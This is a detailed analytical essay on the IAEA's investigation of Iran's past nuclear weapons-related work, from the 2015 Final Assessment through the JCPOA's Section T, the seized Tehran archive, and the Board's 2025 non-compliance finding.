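President George W. Bush declassified the main judgements in December 2007, and almost all the attention went to the first sentence. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory", and Bush complained that support for new sanctions had faded. Many readers took the halt in weapons work to mean that Iran no longer wanted weapons, which the agencies had not said. Gregory Treverton faults the drafters for not explaining that Iran's progress towards a bomb depended mainly on how fast it could accumulate enriched uranium, which it was still producing.

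Senior intelligence officials repeated the central finding through early 2012, and new information tended to confirm it. The IAEA's annex agrees with it about the period up to late 2003. For later years, the agency was concerned that some activities "may still be ongoing", while the Americans had described research with commercial and conventional military uses, some of it also "of limited use for nuclear weapons". Both descriptions could easily apply to the same laboratories.

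## Iran's explosives, modelling and warhead research, and the 2015 findings

The investigation stalled for two years after the 2011 annex. Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 but could not agree on a procedure for addressing the agency's questions. In November 2013 they turned to a series of smaller steps. Only three of the eighteen practical measures that followed concerned possible military dimensions, and by July 2015 Iran had completed one of those three, on detonators.

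On 14 July 2015, the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six major powers, it also signed a "Road-map" with the IAEA. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, the agency would reply with questions, experts would meet in Tehran, and everything had to be finished by 15 October. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) lists seven days of expert meetings and five of visits. The report came out on 2 December and covers the same twelve subjects as the annex.

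The twelve indicators range from weak to strong. Many people outside weapons work want a safe, fast detonator, but very few want to calculate the yield of a nuclear explosion.

### Detonators, accidents and oil wells

Iran and the IAEA made the most progress on the exploding bridgewire detonators. The disputed "alleged studies" documents dated Iran's work on them to 2002 and 2003. In 2008 Iran told the agency that it had developed them for civilian and conventional military uses, and that it had mastered the technology before 2002. It provided a conference paper, a short undated specification in Farsi, and a foreign document showing a civilian use in which several detonators fire together. The IAEA pointed out in 2011 that none of this explained why Iran itself had needed the detonators.

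In May 2014, Iran said its defence ministry had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. An industrial group connected to the ministry had done some preliminary work, and further work from 2002 had produced the detonators. Iran showed inspectors a video of experiments, which it linked to its aerospace industry, and gave them a list of five accidents.

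That explanation could be checked, because accidents that prompted the programme should have happened before it and involved detonators. The IAEA found that the five accidents did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator programme. On 15 October 2015, the last day the Road-map allowed, Iran produced a table of six more explosive accidents, which by its account came from the right period. At least one did not appear to involve a detonator. The second list came seventeen months after the first and fitted better, which looks as if Iran was searching for accidents to match the programme. Bad record-keeping could also explain this, and the agency drew no conclusion either way.

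The safety explanation is also incomplete. It explains why someone would want a detonator that is hard to set off by accident, but not why they would want several to go off at the same moment, which is what worried the agency.

Iran's other explanation is stronger on that point. Iran said that around 2007 the oil and gas industry had needed such detonators for devices that cut through equipment deep in a borehole, and it showed the results of a few tests in which detonators fired almost simultaneously. It said it had suspended the industry's requirement in 2008 because of the agency's interest, and that work on single detonators for the industry began in 2013. The IAEA found this use "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices", accepting that the use exists without accepting that it was Iran's reason. In a 2014 note reproduced by Iran Watch, Iran said it had "proved" the civilian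 purpose. But a need that arose around 2007 cannot explain work done in 2002, and the agency noted that Iran had still not explained what it did between 2000 and 2003.

The agency concluded that the detonators "have characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device". In 2011 it had said they had few non-nuclear applications, but it now added that their civilian and conventional military uses were growing, which made them a weaker indicator of weapons intent. The quoted wording describes the hardware and does not establish what Iran meant to use it for.

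James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, had recommended this sort of restraint in June in *Iran Needs to Come Clean With What, Not Why* (Acton, 2015). He thought it highly likely that Iran had researched the detonators for a nuclear weapon. But its supreme leader had denied that it ever sought one, so officials who were asked about motive had little choice but to lie. Each implausible excuse led to more questions, and Tehran could then complain that the investigation would never end. Acton wanted the IAEA to press Iran hard on what it had done and to drop the question of why. The agency had set a precedent in 2008, when it closed its inquiry into polonium-210, which can help start the chain reaction in a warhead. It did so once it understood the "content and magnitude" of Iran's experiments, without saying whether it believed Iran's explanation that they were basic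 research.

Acton's approach would suit an agency that mainly needs to know whether the work has stopped. But as the accident lists show, inspectors would lose the chance to check the dates, customers and incidents given in a false explanation.

### Multipoint initiation and the diamond expert

The blast from a detonator spreads outwards from a single point, but an implosion bomb needs a smooth wave that converges on the core. A multipoint initiation system reshapes the detonation to produce that wave. One member state told the agency that Iran had access to such a design. The agency independently confirmed that the design existed and which country it came from, and nuclear-armed states said that some known weapons used it.

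In its 2008 submission Iran said it did not understand the subject and denied any such work. In 2015 it said instead that it had had a conventional military need for the technology since the mid-1990s and had put the project into operation from 2007. It showed inspectors "ring wave generators", several of which it had filled with explosive and fired, and said they were meant to improve ordinary munitions. It said it had tested them by trial and error, with few measurements and no written specification. It also acknowledged work on a cylindrical arrangement for an unspecified military purpose, but still denied any work on a spherical or hemispherical one.

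The disagreement had therefore narrowed to the shape of the charge, which is informative because a bomb with a round core needs a round charge. A member state had told the agency about a large experiment with a hemispherical charge in 2003. The 2011 annex placed it "in the region of" Marivan, near the Iraqi border, and the 2015 assessment corrected this to a location called Marivan. According to Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had been the IAEA's chief weapons inspector in Iraq, Iran offered several times to take inspectors there and the agency declined. An outdoor test site might have shown little after so many years, but declining to visit made the claim look weaker. Shape alone is also not conclusive, because two member states had reported smaller hemispherical experiments after 2003 in connection with non-nuclear applications.

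Iran's change of story counts against it, because a government with an innocent use for the technology could have said so in 2008. But armies also keep conventional munitions secret. The IAEA concluded that the technology had characteristics relevant to a nuclear device and to "a small number of alternative applications", wording that leaves less room for other uses than its wording on the detonators.

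The agency suspected the foreign expert who worked in Iran from about 1996 had helped with all this. Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, names him as V. V. Danilenko, a Soviet explosives researcher who had published on nanodiamonds, instruments for studying explosions, and hardening railway switches with explosives. Iran confirmed his stay and said he had come to produce nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds that form when high explosives compress carbon.

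The explanation was plausible because Danilenko was an expert on nanodiamonds. It would also have made a good cover, because someone who can make nanodiamonds knows how to contain and measure an explosion. The IAEA found that details of the 2003 experiment matched Danilenko's publications. They would match whether he had helped with the experiment or someone had invented it after reading his work. The 2015 assessment records the nanodiamond explanation without accepting or rejecting it.

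### The chamber at Parchin

Engineers use the term "hydrodynamic experiments" for explosive tests on a substitute core, because the metal flows like a liquid under the shock. In a 2011 report, the IAEA called these experiments "strong indicators of possible weapon development". It also reported that Iran had built a large steel chamber for them at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and this became the most disputed claim in the report's annex.

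Inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005, after a member state alleged that Iran was testing high explosives there. They used the satellite images they had to choose where to look, and found nothing. Later information pointed to a building they had not visited. According to this information, Iran installed a large cylinder in 2000, put up the building around it, and then raised an earth bank between this building and the next. Commercial satellite images were consistent with that account.

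After the agency asked to see the building in February 2012, satellite images appeared to show Iran shrouding it, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. The director general, Yukiya Amano, entered it on 20 September 2015 with the head of the safeguards department. They found no chamber, but they saw recent refurbishment, a ventilation system that looked incomplete and a floor "with an unusual cross-section".

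Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA tested this with environmental samples, which contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long storage would have left behind. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In October Iran produced an aerial photograph to dispute the agency's satellite images. The agency then obtained more images, which supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had stood at the site in the summer of 2000. It concluded that its information "does not support Iran’s statements on the purpose of the building", and that the work done since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

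The images are better evidence against Iran than the samples. A clean-up thorough enough to remove traces of explosive tests could also have removed traces of stored chemicals. The absence of explosive residue also does little to support the agency's own theory, which involves explosives too. The assessment says that information "indicated" a cylinder matching the expert's published chamber, but it does not conclude that Iran carried out a hydrodynamic test at Parchin.

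Kelley thought the chamber had never existed. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that, days after the annex appeared, he told an interviewer the claim was "highly misleading" because a nuclear bomb contains far more explosive than the chamber could have withstood. His objection rules out a test of a complete, full-size design, but not necessarily a smaller experiment.

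In September 2015, before the sample results, Kelley set out the engineering case against the chamber. The alleged vessel was about 19 metres long and would have weighed some 200 tonnes, and the reinforced concrete around it another 700. Kelley did not believe that Iran could have designed and installed it by 2000 if design work began only in 1999. The factory at Arak that had supposedly made it showed no sign of being able to produce such a vessel. To remove it, workers would have had to break out the concrete piece by piece, cut up the steel and truck away about 900 tonnes of debris. American satellites could photograph the site several times a day, and nobody reported seeing this work. Kelley also saw no need for a chamber, because the tests that the agency had in mind use no uranium, and even tests with small amounts of it need containment only in populated areas.

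The missing demolition is Kelley's best argument, and the IAEA never answered it. The agency established that the cylinder was no longer in the building but did not say how or when it had left. The new images count against Kelley's view that nothing was ever there, although a large cylinder seen from above could be something other than an explosion chamber. Danilenko's 2010 statement that he had been designing a chamber of this type in 1999 and 2000, which Kelley himself reported, also counts against that view. Danilenko did not connect the chamber with Iran, and Kelley suspected that the whole story came from a book about a planned project in Russia. But by Iran's own account, Danilenko was working in Iran in those years.

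Kelley is least convincing about the building work after 2012. He argues that Iran was not removing traces of nuclear material, because it had repaved only one side of the site, and that it most likely wanted to test how good the agency's intelligence was. But if the site held only an ordinary storehouse, Iran could have embarrassed the agency more easily by letting inspectors in. Iran may have had other reasons to keep inspectors out of a military base, but those would not explain the scraping.

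Disagreement about Parchin continued after the final assessment. Truthout's *IAEA’s Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* cites Kelley's judgement that the intelligence was "incorrect" and came from people who did not understand weapons testing. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* calls the work at Parchin an extensive clean-up and reports renewed activity there in recent years.

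### Neutron sources and computer models

According to the 2011 annex, one member state said that Iran had worked on small capsules for a neutron initiator, which releases the neutrons that start a bomb's chain reaction when the core is compressed. Another state said that Iran might have tested the component. Judged by its purpose, this type of neutron source is about as specific to a weapon as anything in the annex.

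In September 2015 Iran denied doing any practical or theoretical work on shock-driven neutron sources. It showed inspectors a laboratory that produced short neutron pulses by a different method, using plasma. By then the agency had decided that one of its indicators in this area was "weaker than previously considered". It did not say which indicator or why. Perhaps the report of the work had become less reliable, or perhaps somebody had found another use for the equipment. The agency published no conclusion about neutron sources and left them out of its overall assessment. Even if a technique has only one plausible use, that helps little when the evidence that anyone worked on it is poor.

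Of the activities in the case, computer modelling came closest to having no purpose other than building a weapon. Two member states had told the IAEA that in 2008 and 2009 Iran modelled the core of a uranium bomb under compression, including how its neutrons would behave and how large the explosion would be. The IAEA had seen the results, and wrote that it was unclear what use such studies could have apart from a nuclear explosive. A different state reported that in 2005 a senior official in Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's organisation had asked a Tehran university for help with a related calculation, on a sphere of uranium compressed by high explosives.

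The surrounding research was much more ambiguous. Iranian academics had openly published papers on the movement of neutrons, which reactor designers study, and on the modelling of explosives, which is also relevant to making armour-piercing shells. When the agency asked about the neutron papers, Iran attributed them to one person's doctoral research and showed inspectors the thesis in April 2015. It refused to discuss its explosives modelling because that work had a strong conventional military side, and it denied ever modelling a nuclear device.

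Inspectors compared the open papers with the secret studies that member states had described and found some matching text, dimensions and other parameters. If the secret studies were genuine, the overlap suggests that the same people, or people who shared their work, did both. A forger could also have produced the overlap by copying from the open papers, though the IAEA evidently did not believe this had happened. It assessed that Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It noted that the calculations were incomplete and fragmented, and that some of the explosives modelling also applied to conventional weapons.

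This is the most direct sentence in the assessment. For the detonators and the initiation system, the agency described what the technology could be used for, but here it named the object that Iran had modelled. It relied on documents and the word of other governments, with no samples or building to examine. The modelling was the strongest indication of purpose, but it was also among the hardest activities to confirm because modelling leaves very little for an inspector to find.

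### What was the missile supposed to carry?

According to the disputed documents, six engineering groups in Project 111, the missile redesign, modelled at least fourteen versions of the payload chamber on computers to see whether the contents would survive launch and re-entry. The agency had no drawing of the warhead, so it had to infer what the warhead was from the equipment around it.

Attachment 2 to the 2011 annex shows how. It is a chart that IAEA staff had presented to member states in February 2008. Across the top are six possible payloads: biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse, satellite and nuclear. Down the side are features from the missile studies:

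- the payload's mass and dimensions
- a box that generates high voltage
- an explosion in the air
- several detonators
- no way to release the chamber or its contents, and no antennas
- a deep shaft in a sketch of a test

A last row takes the whole package together. For each combination, the chart uses a four-step scale of likely, possible, unlikely and impossible.

The chart works by elimination. A satellite has to leave the capsule and needs an antenna, so a sealed chamber without one is a poor fit. A chemical weapon might well burst in the air, but there is no obvious reason to test one down a deep shaft. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the chart listed every feature as "likely" for a nuclear device. The agency made the assessment with experts from states other than the one that supplied the documents, and together they ruled out chemical weapons and every other non-nuclear payload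 that might be designed to burst in the air.

All the features, however, came from the documents whose authenticity Iran denied. The chart therefore shows what the payload would be if the documents were real, and the agency understood this. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), a leaked American cable, describes a briefing that November at which Herman Nackaerts, a senior safeguards official, said that the studies "if correct" pointed to a nuclear payload. Nackaerts called the information credible and comprehensive but said the agency had taken no position on its authenticity. According to the cable, Iran's concession in May had likewise concerned only the technical data.

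The chance that the documents record real work on a nuclear warhead is the chance that they are genuine multiplied by the chance that genuine documents of this kind indicate a nuclear warhead. Someone who thought the documents 70% likely to be genuine and the elimination 95% reliable would arrive at about 67%. Improving the chart can raise only the second figure, however clean the result, because a forger who wanted to incriminate Iran would also have chosen features that suit only a nuclear warhead.

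Two later statements bear on whether the documents were genuine. At the same briefing, according to Scoop's cable, Iran's ambassador ridiculed the green salt project as one Iranian's "lousy drawings", useless to a country whose Isfahan plant was producing hundreds of tons of green salt. If the American diplomats reported this accurately, the ambassador was treating the drawings as the work of an incompetent compatriot, which is hard to reconcile with the documents being a foreign forgery. In 2015 the IAEA likewise called the process "technically flawed" compared with what Iran's declared industry already had.

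The other information came from the workshops that had supposedly made model parts for Project 111. Iran refused access to them before 2011, but in the autumn of 2015 it showed inspectors videos of three and let them visit the two that were still operating. They were the workshops described in the documents, and their equipment and capabilities matched. This is modest evidence that the documents are authentic, but the agency had known since at least 2011 that the workshops existed, and a well-informed forger could have known too.

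### The twelve areas and the overall finding

The table gives the outcome in each area. Where Iran's answer dates from before 2015, the table says so.

| Area | Iran's answer | IAEA outcome, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Management structure | Denied any coordinated weapons programme, but confirmed much of the information about the organisations | A structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work existed before the end of 2003; later activities were not part of a coordinated effort |
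| Procurement | Had enquired about a high-speed camera for a conventional purpose and never bought it; denied that a named company sought high-speed switches | No additional information since 2011; no information on relevant attempts after 2007 |
| Nuclear material | Gave managed access to the Gchine mine in 2014 | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late; any material available to the AMAD Plan was within measurement uncertainty |
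| Nuclear components | No metalwork designed for nuclear devices; would not discuss similar work for other uses | No activity directly traceable to the uranium metal document or to the supply network's weapon design |
| Detonators | Safety, then oil and gas | Characteristics relevant to a nuclear device; growing use elsewhere |
| Multipoint initiation | Conventional munitions; nothing hemispherical | Characteristics relevant to a nuclear device and to a few alternatives |
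| Hydrodynamic experiments | The Parchin building stored chemicals | Evidence does not support Iran's account; no cylinder there in September 2015; verification seriously undermined |
| Modelling | Never modelled a nuclear device | Iran did so before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented form |
| Neutron initiator | No work on shock-driven sources | One indicator downgraded; no conclusion |
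| Preparing a test | None recorded | No additional information since 2011 |
| Fitting a warhead to a missile | Denied the studies (2008) | Two workshops verified; no other new information |
| Fuzing, arming and firing | "An animation game" (2008) | No additional information since 2011 |

The entry on nuclear material also covers an old discrepancy, a uranium shortfall at the Tehran laboratory. The agency re-examined the shortfall in 2014 and concluded that the amount was within the uncertainty of the accounts and measurements.

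The IAEA concluded from these results that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities after that. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain relevant skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications that nuclear material had been diverted in connection with this work, or that the work continued after 2009.

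In its 2011 annex, the agency had warned that some activities might still be going on. The main change in the 2015 assessment was that the agency gave a last date for them. Its evidence ends at that date, but the work may or may not have ended then.

The finding also helps to assess the 2007 American intelligence estimate, which said that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The Washington Times treated the 2011 annex as further proof that the estimate was wrong. The agency's final account supports the estimate on the organised effort. But the estimate counted design work as part of the programme, and that includes modelling a nuclear device. If modelling resumed as early as 2005, the halt was less complete than the estimate's opening sentence suggested, and the two bodies that had been less sure of a complete halt were right to be cautious.

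World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* quotes Amano telling the Board of Governors that the assessment gave "clear answers" on whether Iran had engaged in activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device and whether it was still doing so. Those questions did not cover whether Iran had intended to build a bomb, and others gave their own answers to that. President Hassan Rouhani announced that the agency had admitted Iran "never deviated from its peaceful path". The speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Larijani, accepted that the IAEA had found some research and said such research was "the right of all IAEA members". The American ambassador, Henry Ensher, told the Board that Iran had pursued a coordinated programme of "nuclear weapons-related activities". The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) prints all three statements.

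### Closing the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board unanimously ended the investigation. Its resolution notes that the two sides had carried out all the activities in the Road-map on schedule, and "that this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It contains no statement that Iran had answered the agency's questions. The Road-map had required Iran to supply explanations and attend meetings by certain dates, but set no standard for how good the explanations had to be.

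Five days before the vote, Chin and Lincy (2015) complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that on many of the questions Iran had offered no new information, made bare denials, or given explanations that other evidence contradicted. The agency had been left to repeat most of its evidence from 2011. Chin and Lincy suggested that Iran's cooperation was limited because the larger nuclear deal did not directly depend on the agency's conclusions. For Tehran, though, the deal did depend on ending the inquiry. In late November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had warned that there was "no possibility" of carrying out the deal unless the file was closed. The six powers then drafted the resolution that closed it. The Independent reported that the Board had opted to support the deal with Iran "rather than dwell on its past activities".

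Secretary of State John Kerry replied that closing the item would "in no way preclude" new investigations. Under the deal Iran would apply the Additional Protocol and accept further monitoring, so the agency could better follow up any future concern. Iran had also agreed not to engage in activities that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* also distinguished closing the inquiry into past work from ruling out future investigations, and noted that the agency would keep reporting to the Board every quarter. Amano defended the assessment as "factual, technically sound and balanced" in remarks the IAEA published on the day of the vote.

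The complaint is right about the timetable, since nobody investigating twelve technical subjects for their own sake would have allowed only two months for questions and answers. There is less reason to think that the deal softened the findings, because the assessment directly contradicts Iran about Parchin and modelling, when vaguer language would have been convenient for everyone. Keeping the file open would not necessarily have produced better answers, because Iran had given very few in the years when it was open and sanctions were in force.

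Kerry's reply is about the future, but Chin and Lincy were also worried about what remained unknown. Inspectors looking for a revival of weapons work would want to know how far the earlier work had gone, who had done it and what had happened to the equipment and records. Iran had not told them, and after the vote it was under much less pressure to do so.

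## Iran since 2015: a seized archive, undeclared sites and interrupted inspections

The IAEA had spent years trying to establish what Iran's explosives and modelling work was for. The 2015 nuclear deal instead restricted specific activities. Section T of its first annex, reproduced in UN Security Council (2016), covers four that could contribute to developing a nuclear explosive device. Iran promised not to do any computer modelling of such devices or any work on neutron sources driven by explosives. It could work with multipoint detonation systems and certain very fast cameras for recording explosions, but only for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring, and with prior approval from the Joint Commission, the body through which the parties ran the deal.

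### A list instead of a motive

Inspectors have less to prove when an agreement lists the activities it restricts. Showing a breach of Article II of the NPT requires evidence that an activity was meant to lead to a bomb, but Iran would have breached Section T simply by carrying out a listed activity without permission. For example, using an unapproved camera of a listed type would have been a breach even if Iran had filmed only artillery shells with it.

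The approval rule also meant that Iran would have to state the purpose of such work in an application to the Joint Commission before starting it, so that monitors could compare the stated purpose with what followed. Iran had explained its detonator work years after doing it, and some of its reasons did not fit the dates.

The negotiators could not remove the need for judgement. The restrictions on detonation systems and cameras covered only those "suitable" for a nuclear device, which a specialist can assess by examining the equipment. One of the two absolute bans covered modelling, which is harder to judge and is the activity inspectors are least able to observe. The same computer code can track neutrons through a reactor or a bomb, so an inspector would need to know what the user had put into it.

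In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that "our tools are limited" and that more clarification from the deal's parties would help. Opponents of the deal argued that nobody could check compliance with Section T. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95% of the work under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use the deal's access procedure, which gave Iran and the agency 14 days to settle a request to visit a suspicious site, the Joint Commission up to seven more to advise, and Iran another three to comply. Iran could easily move a computer within those 24 days, though it might not be able to remove every trace of uranium from a building.

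The agency's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline, and wanted agreed specifications for the equipment that should cause concern. Jarrett Blanc, a former State Department official who had helped carry out the deal, doubted that either would help. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought that precise specifications might permit work just below the thresholds. He preferred to investigate case by case. He is right about thresholds, but case-by-case investigation brings back much of the judgement that the specifications were supposed to replace. Russia, which did not want the agency to take on disarmament work, was reluctant to let it develop any new tools for Section T.

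Blanc also pointed out that no one had credibly accused Iran of a barred activity. Seven years later, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) did so in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*. They surveyed several hundred Iranian academic publications, examined 157 closely, and concluded that Iran was probably violating the modelling ban, using universities as cover. This has some precedent, since the *Times* of London published a document in 2009 that described moving weapons-related neutron work to universities under ordinary project arrangements.

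The papers themselves are much weaker evidence. Many use a code developed at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, but reactor designers and universities around the world use it too. The survey selected papers for their possible relevance to weapons and did not compare them with the output of countries that have no suspected weapons programme, so it is hard to tell how much suspicion the papers should raise. Gorwitz and colleagues acknowledge that cover stories for modelling are often difficult to see through.

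Many of the papers also date from 2022 and 2023. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and the IAEA (2025) recorded that Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, on 23 February 2021. Section T was therefore in operation for about five years, and according to Gorwitz and colleagues nobody ever implemented it "in any serious way".

### The archive from Tehran

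In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large collection of paper files and discs about Iran's past nuclear work. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented some of the material on 30 April. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings and added that it evaluates all relevant information it receives but does not discuss that information publicly.

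The 2015 assessment had described an organised effort that did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The archive gave outside experts the impression of a more purposeful effort. A team from Harvard's Belfer Center examined samples of it in Israel in January 2019. The team concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test, and that the programme had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. It also found that the archive did not settle what plans, if any, Iran had had for nuclear weapons since 2003.

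David Albright, who drew on the archive for a 2021 book, calls the AMAD Plan a "crash nuclear weapons program". His 2024 paper with Gorwitz and Giveh reproduces a chart of Project 110, which the IAEA's 2011 annex listed as payload design. They read "Operating System" on the chart as a code name for the weapon itself.

Iran gave the agency three successive declarations of purpose for Fordow, its underground enrichment plant. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Iran began building the plant under the AMAD Plan to make weapon-grade uranium from the low-enriched uranium produced at Natanz. If so, all three declarations left out the original purpose. That would not establish what Iran wanted the plant for when it declared it in 2009, because its plans could have changed by then.

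If the Belfer team read the documents correctly, investigators finally had evidence of a decision to build weapons as well as of a programme. But the decision was about twenty years old, and Iran had halted the programme in 2003. Experts still disagree about the work that followed. The IAEA had found in 2015 that it was not part of a coordinated effort. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes it as a smaller, covert but coordinated effort under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the AMAD Plan's former head. In both accounts, computer modelling continued until 2009, so they differ less about what Iran did than about whether a common leader and a shared aim made the work a programme.

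### Does the archive answer the charge of forgery?

Iran says the archive, like the earlier "alleged studies", is false. The archive came from Israel, which Gareth Porter had accused of forging those studies, so more documents from Israel would not persuade a sceptic. But the archive also led to places that inspectors could visit and swab.

The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three of them, first in 2019 at Turquzabad, an open-air storage site in Tehran, and then in 2020 at Varamin and Marivan. Iran had not declared nuclear material at any of these sites. In its reply, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran complained that the agency's assessments of the sites were "entirely derived" from Israeli claims and documents. That complaint helps the case that the documents are genuine, because inspectors following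 invented documents would have been unlikely to find processed uranium.

Iran blames sabotage, saying that it had found no other plausible explanation for the uranium particles at Turquzabad and that its security services had recently discovered further clues. Anyone who thinks the documents are forged more or less has to accept the sabotage explanation, because otherwise the uranium is an extraordinary coincidence. A saboteur would have had to contaminate several sites and, at Turquzabad, use material with the same signature as particles from a Tehran laboratory. The agency reported that match, but Iran disputes it. Satellite images also show containers moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018, before inspectors went there.

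Wholesale forgery is therefore much harder to believe than it was in 2015. But the swabs cannot authenticate every page of the archive, and they do not explain the anomalies that Porter found in the earlier documents. They show only that uranium was present, and the evidence that it was meant for a weapon still comes mostly from the documents.

### The four sites

In November 2024 the Board of Governors asked for a full assessment of any undeclared nuclear material in Iran and of Iran's cooperation. The IAEA's resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), appeared on 31 May 2025. In it, as Albright and colleagues point out, the agency said for the first time that the sites were connected.

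The oldest undeclared site was Lavisan-Shian, the former headquarters, which Iran had cleared too thoroughly for inspectors to take samples. The agency now assessed that technicians there had used natural uranium metal in 2003 to make explosively driven neutron sources, and had tested them in scaled-down implosion systems. In 2015 it had published no conclusion on neutron sources. The metal was part of about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal that the same Tehran laboratory had produced. Some uranium from those experiments was still unaccounted for, although the agency had attributed an earlier shortfall at the laboratory to measurement uncertainty.

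The agency assessed that Iran carried out four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, and that it was also planning a "cold test", in which natural or depleted uranium would probably have replaced the weapon-grade core. The agency did not know whether the cold test took place. Iran had denied any work on hemispherical charges. Its 2025 reply places the site's bunker at Abadeh, in the south of the country, far from the border town of Marivan. Iran had offered the agency visits to Marivan, and Kelley criticised the agency for declining them, but those visits may therefore have been to the wrong place.

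Iran said the Marivan site was a former mine where people had destroyed old munitions, and that scavengers looking for scrap iron had knocked down an abandoned building. Destroying munitions would explain explosions but not man-made uranium. Albright and colleagues say Iran hastily razed the support area after the agency first asked to visit in 2019. Inspectors visited the site in August 2020 but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

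Varamin was a pilot plant for converting uranium, according to the agency, and Iran emptied it in late 2003 and early 2004. Iran said it had been a factory for sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, and had closed because it was uneconomic. Inspectors looked for sodium sulphate and found none. Iran replied, correctly, that this did not prove there had never been any, but its explanation for the building at Parchin had failed the same kind of test. The agency concluded that workers had sorted the plant's equipment by how contaminated it was and whether it was "essential", and that much of it ended up at Turquzabad.

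That sorting is evidence of intent, because a government that hoped to resume the work would keep the useful parts, while one that wanted only to hide its past work could have destroyed everything. But officials also keep expensive equipment out of habit, and the agency has no evidence that anyone used it again. The contents of Turquzabad left the site in 2018, and their whereabouts are unknown.

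Not all the traces fit this account fully. According to Iran's reply, neither side could explain particles from Turquzabad that contained uranium enriched up to 18%. Iran also objected that the agency had raised the uranium metal and the neutron sources for the first time without showing it any supporting documents, a fair complaint that it had also made in 2008. Its claim that the Board had settled all these matters in 2015 is less convincing, because the Board could hardly have settled the meaning of samples that inspectors had not yet taken.

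### The Board's finding and what others said that year

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The vote was 19 to three with 11 abstentions, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. It was the first such finding against Iran in twenty years. The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also stated that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

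Israel began bombing Iran the next day. A few days later Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. American intelligence had also assessed in March that Iran was not building one. These statements were consistent with the Board's finding, though many people thought otherwise. The finding concerned Iran's compliance with its safeguards obligations, not whether it was building a weapon.

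| Statement | Period | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA report, May 2025 | Until the early 2000s, with storage until 2018 | A past organised programme and undeclared material |
| Board finding, June 2025 | Since 2019 | Iran's cooperation with inspectors |
| US intelligence, March 2025 | The time of writing | Whether Iran was building a weapon, and whether its leader had authorised it |
| Grossi, June 2025 | The period before the strikes | Whether the agency had evidence of a current, systematic effort |

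Iran could have run a weapons programme until 2003, hidden what was left of it, obstructed inspectors from 2019 and still not have been building a bomb in 2025. But its history does make a weapons programme more plausible than it would be in a country that had never had one.

Grossi's statement also rested on limited access. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years earlier and refused to give the agency early notice of new nuclear plants, so finding nothing was weaker evidence than it would have been with fuller access. American intelligence did not depend on the inspectors' access, but its judgement concerned the intentions of one man, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who is now dead.

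### Losing track of the uranium

The June strikes, which the United States joined, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another critical resolution in November, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported.

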